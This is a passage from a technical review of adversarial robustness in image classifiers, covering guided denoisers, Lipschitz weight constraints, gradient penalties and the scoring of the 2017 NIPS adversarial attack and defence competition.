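Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, followed FGSM perturbations through networks with 56 and 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, and compared them with random noise of the same size. Both kinds of perturbation grew in the first two of each network's three stages, the adversarial ones faster. In the last stage the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones jumped sharply near the end, even though fewer directions in that stage magnify their input than in earlier ones. Their explanation is that by the final layers, the adversarial perturbation pointed much more closely along the direction that those layers magnify most, while the random perturbation did not.

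More recent measurements suggest that the growth is also uneven. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested four networks on each of three image collections. They measured how much a harmless change, such as a crop, a flip or random noise, normally grows from each layer to the next. About 87.5% of the attacked images exceeded that normal range in at least one step, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest single step accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth.

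Amplification also affects defences that round a network's internal values to a few levels, which erases small changes with little computation. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rounded the first layer's values to three bits. This reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked images only up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 3. Above that, rounding pushed values into the wrong level and increased the difference. In deeper layers even a faint attack can grow past this point, so they combined rounding with a weight penalty that discourages this growth.

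### Relative growth and the Lipschitz constant

Error amplification resembles the growth that a Lipschitz constant limits, but $E_l$ is a relative measure. With $\Delta_l = f_l(x_p)-f_l(x)$, the change from one layer to the next is

$$\frac{E_{l+1}}{E_l} = \frac{|\Delta_{l+1}|}{|\Delta_l|}\cdot\frac{|f_l(x)|}{|f_{l+1}(x)|} .$$

The first factor is the growth of the perturbation, which cannot exceed the layer's Lipschitz constant. The second is greater than 1 whenever the layer shrinks the clean signal. If a layer halves the perturbation but cuts the clean signal to a quarter, $E_l$ doubles even though the perturbation has shrunk.

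This may explain why *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) attributes error amplification to the ReLU layers and finds that convolutional layers counteract it. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. But it discards the negative part of the signal, so the same perturbation can be a larger share of what remains. A weight constraint limits only the first factor, so it does not by itself prevent $E_l$ from rising.

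### Training on the classifier's outputs

Since a small pixel error could still grow into a large error at the top of the network, Liao and colleagues moved the loss there. The guided denoiser has the same U-net, but its loss compares the classifier's values at a high layer $l$:

$$L = |f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)| .$$

In each training step, the clean image goes through the classifier, and the attacked image goes through the denoiser and then the classifier. Backpropagation carries the difference between the two results through the classifier to the denoiser, and only the denoiser's weights change. An attacker who has both networks can compute gradients along the same path.

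There are three versions, which differ in what they compare:

- **Feature guidance** uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which carry the most detail.
- **Logit guidance** uses the logits, the scores for the 1,000 classes just before the classifier converts them to probabilities.
- **Label guidance** replaces the comparison with the classifier's ordinary loss on the denoised image. It is the only version that needs the correct label of each training image.

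The linear score from the first section, whose weights are all equally large, shows how far pixel loss and guided loss can diverge. A denoiser that cuts the change at every pixel from 0.1 to 0.025 still leaves the score off by 0.196. Another denoiser leaves an error of 0.1 at every pixel, as large as with no denoising, but half of the errors raise the score and half lower it, so they cancel and the score is exactly right. The second denoiser therefore has the lower guided loss despite its higher pixel loss.

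### Accuracy with each defence

Liao and colleagues compared their denoisers with ensemble adversarial training, then the leading defence on ImageNet. In this form of adversarial training, some of the attacked images are generated using other, fixed networks. The table gives averages over FGSM and four-step repeated FGSM.

| Defence | Clean | Inception v3 attacks, ε = 4 | Inception v3 attacks, ε = 16 | Inception v4 attacks, ε = 4 | Inception v4 attacks, ε = 16 |
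|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-loss denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature guidance | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit guidance | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Label guidance | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing only the loss, to logit guidance, raised accuracy at an $\varepsilon$ of 16 from 13.8% to 69.2%. Accuracy on clean images was half a point lower than with no defence. In the layer-by-layer measurement, logit guidance reduced the perturbation at the top of the network to about the level of Gaussian noise. Liao and colleagues chose this version as their default because it best balanced accuracy on clean and attacked images.

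The averages combine two attacks with different results, which Liao and colleagues report separately in the supplement. These figures are for the Inception v3 attacks.

| Defence | FGSM, ε = 4 | Repeated FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Repeated FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 7.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Pixel-loss denoiser | 31.0% | 8.9% | 21.8% | 5.9% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 71.7% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 57.7% |
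| Feature guidance | 75.2% | 72.2% | 71.6% | 63.2% |
| Logit guidance | 76.0% | 74.5% | 74.2% | 64.1% |
| Label guidance | 76.2% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 70.5% |

With logit guidance, accuracy fell only two points below the clean level under FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 16, but twelve points below it under four-step repeated FGSM. Much of the defence's high average accuracy therefore comes from the weaker attack.

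With label guidance, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 76.2% under FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 4. An attacker can always leave the image alone, so accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation cannot exceed clean accuracy. The FGSM figure is therefore not a true measure of robustness. The perturbations reduced the bare classifier's accuracy but slightly raised it when the denoiser was in place. One possible cause is label leaking, which Liao and colleagues mention as a known problem with FGSM. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, so a denoiser trained with labels could learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

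The comparison with ensemble adversarial training also has a weakness, because the Inception v3 attacks used the gradients of the ordinary network, whose weights differ from those of the adversarially trained one. When Liao and colleagues recomputed the attacks on the adversarially trained network, its accuracy rose slightly, to 71.4% at an $\varepsilon$ of 4 and 61.7% at 16. A network's own gradients should normally produce a more damaging attack than another network's, so gradient masking may have inflated this baseline's accuracy. A logit-guided denoiser trained for the adversarially trained network raised the two figures to 75.0% and 72.5%. With ordinary Inception v3, the denoiser's accuracy was about the same at the smaller $\varepsilon$ and three points lower at the larger.

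In a harder transfer test, Liao and colleagues computed attacks on five networks at once. Under FGSM with an $\varepsilon$ of 16, accuracy was 70.5% with logit guidance and 50.2% with ensemble adversarial training. Under eight-step repeated FGSM of the same size, the figures were 59.4% and 59.3%. They report a large overall margin for their method, but it led by only 0.1 percentage points against the most damaging of the four attacks.

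They also count the denoiser's smaller training requirements as an advantage. It needed only 30,000 clean images, whereas ensemble adversarial training used the full ImageNet training set for about 200 passes. The reduction applies only to the defence, because the denoiser relies on a classifier already trained on the full set.

### A different network and unseen classes

Adversarial training changes the classifier, so it has to be repeated for each new network. A denoiser is a separate component that might work with several classifiers. To test this, Liao and colleagues put the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet and compared it with one guided by the ResNet itself.

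| Defence for the ResNet | Clean | FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Repeated FGSM, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 68.5% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| Denoiser guided by Inception v3 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| Denoiser guided by the ResNet | 78.4% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 68.1% |

The borrowed denoiser came within about 1.5 points of the custom one throughout. The images were the same as in the Inception v3 tests, so the FGSM perturbations targeted Inception v3 rather than the ResNet, which is why the undefended ResNet still classified 68.5% correctly at an $\varepsilon$ of 4. The denoiser had learned to undo the attacks on Inception v3, and the result shows that a second classifier can use the corrected images. It remains unclear how well the borrowed denoiser would handle perturbations designed for the ResNet.

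For the other transfer test, they trained a logit-guided denoiser on images from 750 classes and tested it on the remaining 250. The classifier had been trained on all 1,000 classes, so the test classes were new only to the denoiser. Under the Inception v3 attacks, average accuracy was 73.9% at an $\varepsilon$ of 4 and 65.7% at 16, compared with 75.2% and 69.2% for the denoiser trained on every class. Most of the loss came from FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 16, where accuracy was 68.4% instead of 74.2%. Under the Inception v4 attacks, there was almost no loss. The denoiser had evidently learned regularities in the perturbations that depend little on the image's content, although it was tested on the same attack methods used in its training.

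### Denoised images with more noise than the attacked ones

The layer-by-layer measurement also showed, unexpectedly, that the logit-guided denoiser increased the noise at the input. Its output images were further from the clean images, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were.

Liao and colleagues investigated by plotting the perturbation that each denoiser removed, $d\hat{x}$, against the one that the attack had added, $dx^* = x^* - x$. A perfect denoiser would put every point on the line $d\hat{x} = dx^*$. They fitted a line $d\hat{x} = k\,dx^*$ instead, which means that on average the denoised image keeps an error of

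$$\hat{x} - x = dx^* - d\hat{x} \approx (1-k)\,dx^* .$$

The pixel-loss denoiser had a $k$ below 1, so part of the attack remained, while the logit-guided denoiser had a $k$ above 1, so its average error had the opposite sign to the attack. If $k$ were 1.2, the denoised image would contain a reversed copy of the attack at a fifth of its strength. The attack raises the classifier's loss, so a weak reversed copy should tend to lower it. This is another possible reason why accuracy under FGSM could exceed clean accuracy.

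For overcorrection alone to leave more noise than the attack added, $k$ would have to be above 2. The logit-guided denoiser's estimates also scattered widely around the fitted line, and Liao and colleagues attribute the high pixel noise to this scatter. The guided loss penalises errors only if their combined effect changes the classifier's high-level outputs.

To test whether the pixel-loss denoiser failed because it removed too little of the attack, they doubled the perturbation it subtracted, which brought $k$ close to 1. Accuracy under the Inception v3 attacks rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at an $\varepsilon$ of 4 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at 16, while clean accuracy fell to 73.7%. Undercorrection therefore partly explained the failure. Logit guidance still did much better, at 75.2% and 69.2%, even though its images were noisier.

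The guided denoiser adds a learned correction to the pixels that cleans the classifier's high-level outputs. The corrected image can be less like the original than the attacked image was, so "denoising" is a misleading name. The ResNet result is evidence that the correction works on more than one network. A mean, Gaussian or median filter cannot increase the largest pixel difference between a clean image and its attacked version, but the guided loss does not ensure that the two stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other after denoising. A classifier guaranteed to be correct for every change up to $\varepsilon$ could therefore lose that guarantee with a guided denoiser in front of it.

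## Weight constraints: how they work and how they do against gradient-sign attacks

A weight constraint changes the classifier, whereas the guided denoiser corrects only the image. The constraint's limits are part of the trained network, so they apply to every perturbation, including ones not used in training.

### The product bound

Take a network of two layers, $f(x)=\phi_2(\phi_1(x))$, with Lipschitz constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the first layer's output by at most $L_1\|\delta\|$. The second layer receives that change as its input, so

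$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le L_2\,\|\phi_1(x+\delta)-\phi_1(x)\| \le L_2L_1\|\delta\| .$$

Repeating the step for $D$ layers gives the product bound, $L\le L_1L_2\cdots L_D$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this bound for any norm, provided the same norm is used at every layer. For a layer of weighted sums followed by a ReLU, $L_i$ is at most the operator norm $\|W_i\|$, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs.

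Suppose a perturbation of length 0.03 passes through three layers, each with an operator norm of 2. Its length can double at each layer, to 0.06, 0.12 and then 0.24. If each norm were 1, the length could not exceed 0.03, however many layers there were. Whether a change of 0.24 can alter the label depends on the margin. If the correct class leads by 1 and no score moves by more than 0.24, the lead shrinks by at most 0.48 and the label stays the same.

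Residual networks need extra care because they add a block's input to its output. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a block with a constant of 1 can still double a perturbation, and twenty such blocks could multiply it by about a million. *Parseval Networks* replaces the sum with a weighted average, whose constant is at most 1 if each part's constant is at most 1.

The product bound is often far higher than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has an operator norm of 2 and the bound is 4. Together the layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, calculated product bounds between $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$ for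 their networks. The steepest gradients they measured on CIFAR-10 test images were about 2 to 14 for networks without a defence. The true constants lie in between, since gradients at a sample of points can only underestimate them.

### Limits and penalties on the weights

A layer's spectral norm, or Euclidean operator norm, is its largest singular value $\sigma_1$. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and methods differ in which singular values they change. The table shows the effect of each method on a layer with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.25. The penalties take a single step of strength 0.1, and the other methods enforce a limit of 1.

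| Method | Rule | Singular values afterwards | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | $W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)W$ | 3.6, 0.9, 0.225 | Penalty |
| Spectral norm penalty | $W \leftarrow W-\lambda\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$ | 3.6, 1, 0.25 | Penalty |
| Spectral normalisation | $W \leftarrow W/\max(1,\sigma_1/c)$ | 1, 0.25, 0.0625 | Hard limit $c$ |
| Spectral cap | $\sigma \leftarrow \min(c,\sigma)$ | 1, 1, 0.25 | Hard limit $c$ |
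| Parseval | $W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W-\beta WW^\top W$, repeated | about 1, 1, 1 | Approximate limit |

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the output and input directions for $\sigma_1$. Power iteration finds $u_1$ and $v_1$ with little compute by multiplying a random vector by $W$ and $W^\top$ in turn.

Training balances a penalty against the rest of the loss, so no one knows the final norm in advance. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception for weight decay with Muon, a recent rule for updating weights. Each Muon update adds at most $\eta$ to the spectral norm $w$. With decay strength $\lambda$, growth and decay balance when $w=(1-\eta\lambda)w+\eta$, which gives $w=1/\lambda$. A decay strength of 0.1 therefore enforces a hard limit of 10. The more common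 AdamW rule does not bound its updates this way, so weight decay with AdamW remains a penalty.

The Parseval method starts from a penalty on the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, which is zero when all the singular values are 1. Reaching zero after every training update would cost too much, so the method takes only one step towards it. That step turns each singular value $\sigma$ into

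$$(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3 ,$$

which lowers values moderately above 1 and raises those below it. With the $\beta$ of 0.0003 that the method uses on CIFAR-10, a value of 2 falls only to 1.998 in one step. Over many steps the effect is strong, and histograms of a trained network's singular values show them packed closely around 1. The last layer has only ordinary weight decay, so there is no preset limit for the network as a whole.

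A hard limit is useful only if it applies to the operator norm of the whole layer. In a convolutional layer, this norm can exceed that of the kernel because the layer uses each input value at several positions. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, limited the kernel norms of a network's two convolutional layers to 1.60 and found that the layers' true norms were 7.72 and 7.45. The product of the two norms was therefore about 58 instead of the intended 2.56. The method they propose runs power iteration on the whole convolution and keeps both norms at 1.60. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, also changes the layer's norm, and Finlay and colleagues point out that the Parseval method leaves this factor out.

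### Parseval networks under FGSM

The main tests in *Parseval Networks* compare 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The baseline used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The attack was FGSM, but the paper does not make clear whether each network was attacked with perturbations computed from its own gradients.

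The paper gives the perturbation size as a signal-to-noise ratio, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$. A ratio of 40 means the perturbation's Euclidean length is 1% of the image's. If a typical pixel value is 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, this corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.3/255. The table converts the other sizes the same way, so its $\varepsilon$ values are rough.

| Images | Network | Clean | ε ≈ 0.4/255 | ε ≈ 0.7/255 | ε ≈ 1.3/255 | ε ≈ 2.9/255 |
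|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 95.6% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| | Parseval | 96.3% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| | Baseline, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| | Parseval, adversarially trained | 96.1% | 92.5% | 90.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 79.7% | 65.8% | 57.3% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| | Parseval | 80.7% | 72.4% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
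| | Baseline, adversarially trained | 79.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| | Parseval, adversarially trained | 80.2% | 73.4% | 67.2% | 58.9% | 39.6% |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks did better at every size and lost no clean accuracy. The largest gain was nearly 11 points, on CIFAR-100. In the paper's tests of fully connected networks, the Parseval versions did better than weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about as well as adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

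Adversarial training helped much more than the Parseval method against the largest perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it raised the baseline's accuracy by almost 18 points, while the Parseval method raised it by 2. Combining the two did not always help. On CIFAR-100 at that size, the combination scored 12 points below adversarial training alone and slightly below the Parseval network without adversarial training. A variant that kept the near-orthogonal weights but dropped the weighted averages scored 52.6% in the same test, so the averages may have caused the drop.

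The adversarially trained networks were trained on the same one-step attack used to test them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that such training can leave a network defenceless against PGD, so these high scores are weak evidence of robustness. The constraint also limits how much a network can amplify the Euclidean length of a change, whereas FGSM changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, which on a CIFAR image is a Euclidean length of about $55\varepsilon$. Even a network with a Euclidean constant of 1 could turn a change of 0.01 per pixel value into an output change of 0.55.

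### Penalties on the gradient and what they can miss

A defender can also penalise the network's sensitivity directly and leave the weights free. Finlay and colleagues add the steepest loss gradient in each training batch to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y)\big]+\lambda\max_{x\in\text{batch}}\|\nabla_xJ(x,y)\| .$$

Jacobian penalties do the same with the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs. For logits $z$, predicted probabilities $p$ and a one-hot correct label $y$, $\nabla_xJ=(p-y)\nabla_xz$. The loss gradient therefore captures the Jacobian in only one direction, $p-y$, but takes much less computation. Adversarial training with small FGSM steps has a similar effect, since to first order each step raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial J/\partial x_i|$.

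These penalties are all soft and apply only at or very near the training images. Luo and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant is the steepest gradient anywhere in the input space. A network could be flat within 0.01 of every training image and steep just beyond, which would satisfy the penalties but leave adversarial examples nearby.

The loss gradient can also be small because the network is confident. For example, suppose a two-class linear classifier has score $s=w\cdot x$, a threshold at zero and the usual loss, which is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for an image in the positive class. The length of the gradient is $\|w\|/(1+e^{s})$, or $0.12\|w\|$ at a score of 2. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises that score to 20 and makes the gradient about six million times smaller, but the adversarial examples stay the same. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still find them unless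 the computer rounded the gradient to zero.

This objection applies to gradient and Jacobian penalties and to adversarial training with very small steps, but not to hard limits on operator norms, which hold between and beyond the training images and rule out the tenfold rescaling. Weight penalties fall in between, because the norms they produce also hold everywhere but may be large.

### Lipschitz regularisation of the loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

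Finlay and colleagues tested their penalty with seven attacks, giving the attacker full access to the network, and reported results for the strongest attack in each norm, which was always PGD. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 34-layer residual network, with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Squashing" is an extra layer that applies $t\tanh(z/t)$ to the logits to limit their range. Adversarial training here used single steps with a Euclidean length of only 0.01.

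| Defence | Clean | Euclidean, ε = 0.1 | Euclidean, ε = 1.5 | Maximum norm, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 46.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.7% | 80.9% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Squashing | 96.0% | 76.0% | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| Penalty and squashing | 95.8% | 80.4% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial training | 96.4% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training and penalty | 95.9% | 87.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
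| Adversarial training and squashing | 96.2% | 87.3% | 12.8% | 37.6% |
| All three | 95.9% | 87.9% | 21.4% | 36.2% |

The penalty alone raised accuracy by 35 points against perturbations of Euclidean size 0.1. This size is a fifth of the RobustBench limit, and it changes each pixel value by less than 0.5/255 if the attack spreads it evenly. At 8/255, the penalty alone barely helped. This fits the objection that gradient penalties protect a network only very close to the data, although a network that is moderately steep everywhere would fail in the same way.

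Nearly all the accuracy at 8/255 came from the squashing layer. Its $\tanh$ function keeps the logits in the same order, so any real gain must come from its effect on training. It also flattens gradients, which could cause PGD to miss adversarial examples. The Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, was no more effective than PGD on any of the networks. This is some evidence against gradient masking, though the attack ran on only 1,000 images. Finlay and colleagues credit their best result at 8/255 to the combination that includes the penalty, but their detailed figures show that the network without the penalty did slightly better.

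On CIFAR-100, accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean size 0.1 was 26% with no defence, 46% with Euclidean adversarial training and 57% with all three methods. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 79%.

### Spectral normalisation with adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues combined a hard limit on the weights with adversarial training and found that the limit helped mainly on images not used in training. They trained and tested each network with 15-step PGD, limiting the Euclidean length of each perturbation to 5% of the average input's length, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10. This figure is not comparable with the RobustBench limit of 0.5, because the inputs must have been on a wider scale than 0–1. It implies an average input length of 49, which on the 0–1 scale would require almost white pictures. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

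| Network | Training images, no limit | Training images, with limit | Test images, no limit | Test images, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 92% | 50% | 62% |
| Inception | 99% | 100% | 53% | 58% |
| ResNet | 99% | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| Two hidden layers, fully connected | 93% | 66% | 35% | 48% |

Without a limit, AlexNet resisted attacks on almost every training image but on only half of the test images. The limit narrowed that gap. Other methods of reducing overfitting also narrowed it, but by less. Accuracy on the test images was 48% with none of these methods, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reducing overfitting in general rather than from limiting error amplification. The comparison also favours spectral normalisation, because Farnia and colleagues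 chose the best of several limits but report only one strength of weight decay.

The gains were smaller on easier images. AlexNet's accuracy under the same kind of attack rose from 78% to 81% on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, and the accuracy of several MNIST networks barely changed. Spectral normalisation also made AlexNet more robust without adversarial training, but adversarial training alone helped more.

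### The accuracy cost of tight limits

Suppose two images from different classes are a Euclidean distance of 1 apart, and the network's Lipschitz constant is $L$. The difference between the two classes' scores can change by at most $\sqrt2L$ between the images. With $L=1$, the correct class cannot lead by more than 0.71 on both images, which corresponds to a probability of 67% in a two-class problem. With $L=16$, the lead could be 11.3, which corresponds to a probability of nearly 100%. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tightly limited network has to smooth over sharp boundaries between classes and so remains underconfident.

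A network with a small constant can still label accurately, because dividing all the scores by $L$ reduces the constant to 1 and leaves every label unchanged. Training is difficult because the usual loss rewards more confidence than the limited network can reach. *LipSSD* (2026), on object detection, adds that limiting only the largest singular value lets gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers, which restricts what the network can learn.

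Chiron and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with hard Euclidean limits and no adversarial training. They used AutoAttack with a Euclidean $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, a much harder test than FGSM. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of 49 earlier defences, in eight cases by more than 30 points.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
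|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Limit L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% |
| Limit L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% |
| Limit L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% |
| Limit L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% |
| Limit L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% |
| PGD adversarial training, no limit | 87.0% | 61.9% |

Hard limits evidently provide real robustness, since even with the loosest limit the network classified a third of the images correctly under an attack that defeated the standard network. However, a limit of 1 reduced clean accuracy so much that the network also did worse under attack than with a limit of 4. Adversarial training did better still, with about the same clean accuracy as a limit of 32 and 20 points higher accuracy under attack.

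Weight constraints have so far reduced accuracy much more in large networks. Newhouse and colleagues enforced limits throughout the training of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Without a limit, a model with 145 million weights predicted the next piece of text correctly 39.4% of the time. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, its accuracy fell to 21.2%, and matching the unconstrained model's accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$. The true Lipschitz constant of the model with that larger bound is probably far lower, because the largest internal value they observed in it was 160.

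They tested robustness only on two small fully connected networks, not on the transformers, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and Euclidean perturbations of increasing size. Both networks had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619. Accuracy fell more slowly in the network with the smaller bound.

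## Results in competitions against unseen attackers

In most of the tests described so far, the designers of a defence also chose the attacks. They may have unintentionally picked weak ones, or adjusted the defence until it stopped the attacks they had. In a competition, independent teams write the attacks and win by breaking the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* is the organisers' report on a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 at NIPS, a machine learning conference. It argues that a contest simulates a real security problem much better than a designer's own tests do, though a contest is less conclusive than a proof.

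The attackers in that contest submitted programs that had to alter images without inspecting the final defences or querying them. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that the attackers therefore had to look for generic adversarial examples, which are much easier to resist than examples made for one particular model. A good score in such a contest is evidence that a defence resists transfer attacks, but little evidence that it would resist an adaptive attacker.

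Attackers could still guess which classifiers they would face. Few teams had the resources for adversarial training on ImageNet, so many defences used the same few public adversarially trained networks. Attackers downloaded these networks and computed perturbations on them. When a defence put a filter or denoiser in front of such a network, the attack was close to an oblivious one.

### The 2017 rules

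Teams submitted 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. The organisers collected 5,000 new images in the ImageNet classes, kept them secret and divided them into batches of 100. For each batch they drew $\varepsilon$ at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, which all values of $\varepsilon$ in this section use. An attack had 500 seconds to alter a batch, and the organisers cut back any change larger than $\varepsilon$. Every defence then classified every altered image. With $A$ for the set of attacks, $N$ for the number of images and $y_k$ for the correct label of image $I_k$, the score of a defence $d$ was

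$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

Attacks that crashed or ran out of time on some images did not count. The winner's 691,044 points and its score of 0.9532 imply a maximum of 725,000 points, so 145 of the 156 attacks counted. A single attack that defeated a defence on every image would therefore have lowered that defence's score by only 0.7 percentage points.

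Many of the attacks were also weak. Plain FGSM, which the organisers entered as a baseline, fooled the defences only 35% of the time on average but still ranked 44th among the untargeted attacks. The best attack fooled them 78% of the time. Targeted attacks counted as much as untargeted ones, and they rarely transfer to networks the attacker didn't use.

The contest images were also easy to classify, because the organisers labelled them with an existing classifier and then checked the labels by hand. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) found that Inception v3 correctly classified 96.9% of the contest's 1,000 unattacked practice images. The same network scored 76.7% on ordinary ImageNet images in tests by Liao and colleagues. Contest scores are therefore not comparable with the accuracies in earlier sections.

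| Rank | Team | Average score | Score under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.9532 | 0.1184 |
| 2 | iyswim | 0.9235 | 0.2520 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 0.9148 | 0.2666 |
| 4 | erko | 0.9120 | 0.2920 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 0.9106 | 0.0682 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 0.8717 | 0.5358 |
| 56 | Baseline: adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.7729 | 0.0186 |

### The guided denoiser and the runner-up

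TSAIL, the team of Liao and colleagues, entered four classifiers, two of them with ensemble adversarial training, and gave each its own denoiser, guided by that classifier's last feature maps. They trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack with an $\varepsilon$ of 16, mostly iterated attacks on several networks at once. The entry chose the class with the highest average logit across the four classifiers. It needed about 51 seconds per batch, compared with 126 for the runner-up. TSAIL also won both attack tracks, so the team could practise against what proved to be the strongest untargeted attack on average.

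The runner-up, iyswim, used the same network as the organisers' baseline. It resized each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels, padded it at random to 331, and averaged the predictions over 30 such versions. This raised the score from 0.773 to 0.924. The baseline had classified only 1.9% of the images correctly under its worst attack, presumably because attackers had computed perturbations on that network. Small random shifts spoiled many of these perturbations. The guided denoiser's effect can't be isolated in the same way, because nobody submitted TSAIL's four classifiers without their denoisers.

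### The median-filter entry

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, competing as erko, came fourth with a score of 0.912. The entry put a 2×2 median filter in front of an ensemble of adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions. Berdibekov's own tests used contest images, an $\varepsilon$ of 16 and a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack. None of the attacks took the filter into account. The table gives the accuracy of an ensemble of four networks.

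| Networks on which Berdibekov computed the attack | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.5% | 85.6% |
| Seven networks without adversarial training | 71.3% | 65.0% |
| The ensemble's own four networks | 0% | 60.6% |
| Nine networks, including those four | 0.6% | 56.9% |

The filter helped greatly when the attack targeted the ensemble's own networks, but it lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points against attacks on other networks. The percentages are all multiples of 1/160, so the sample was probably 160 images and the smaller differences are uncertain. However, the filter also lowered the accuracy of each adversarially trained network tested alone against these attacks.

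Filtering changed accuracy by at most five points on Inception v4, which had no adversarial training and which none of the attacks used. Berdibekov speculated that median filtering does not clean adversarial examples. The results suggest that it instead disturbs the close fit between a perturbation and the network the attacker designed it for. This was useful in a contest where attackers had the defenders' networks but not their filters.

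The benefit was shrinking before the contest ended. Berdibekov reported that other teams had developed smoother perturbations, which fooled smoothing-based defences up to 50–60% of the time.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. TSAIL's fell to 11.8%, the second lowest of the top five. The highest of any entry was 53.6%, for a defence that had finished 24th.

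The 2018 contest used a stricter rule, which Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, call "all-or-nothing". An image counts only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big].$$

Suppose one defence stops nine out of ten attacks on every image, while another stops all ten on 60% of the images and none on the rest. Under the 2017 rule, which averages over attacks, the first defence wins by 90% to 60%. The 2018 rule counts an image only if the defence stops every attack on it, so the second defence wins by 60% to zero.

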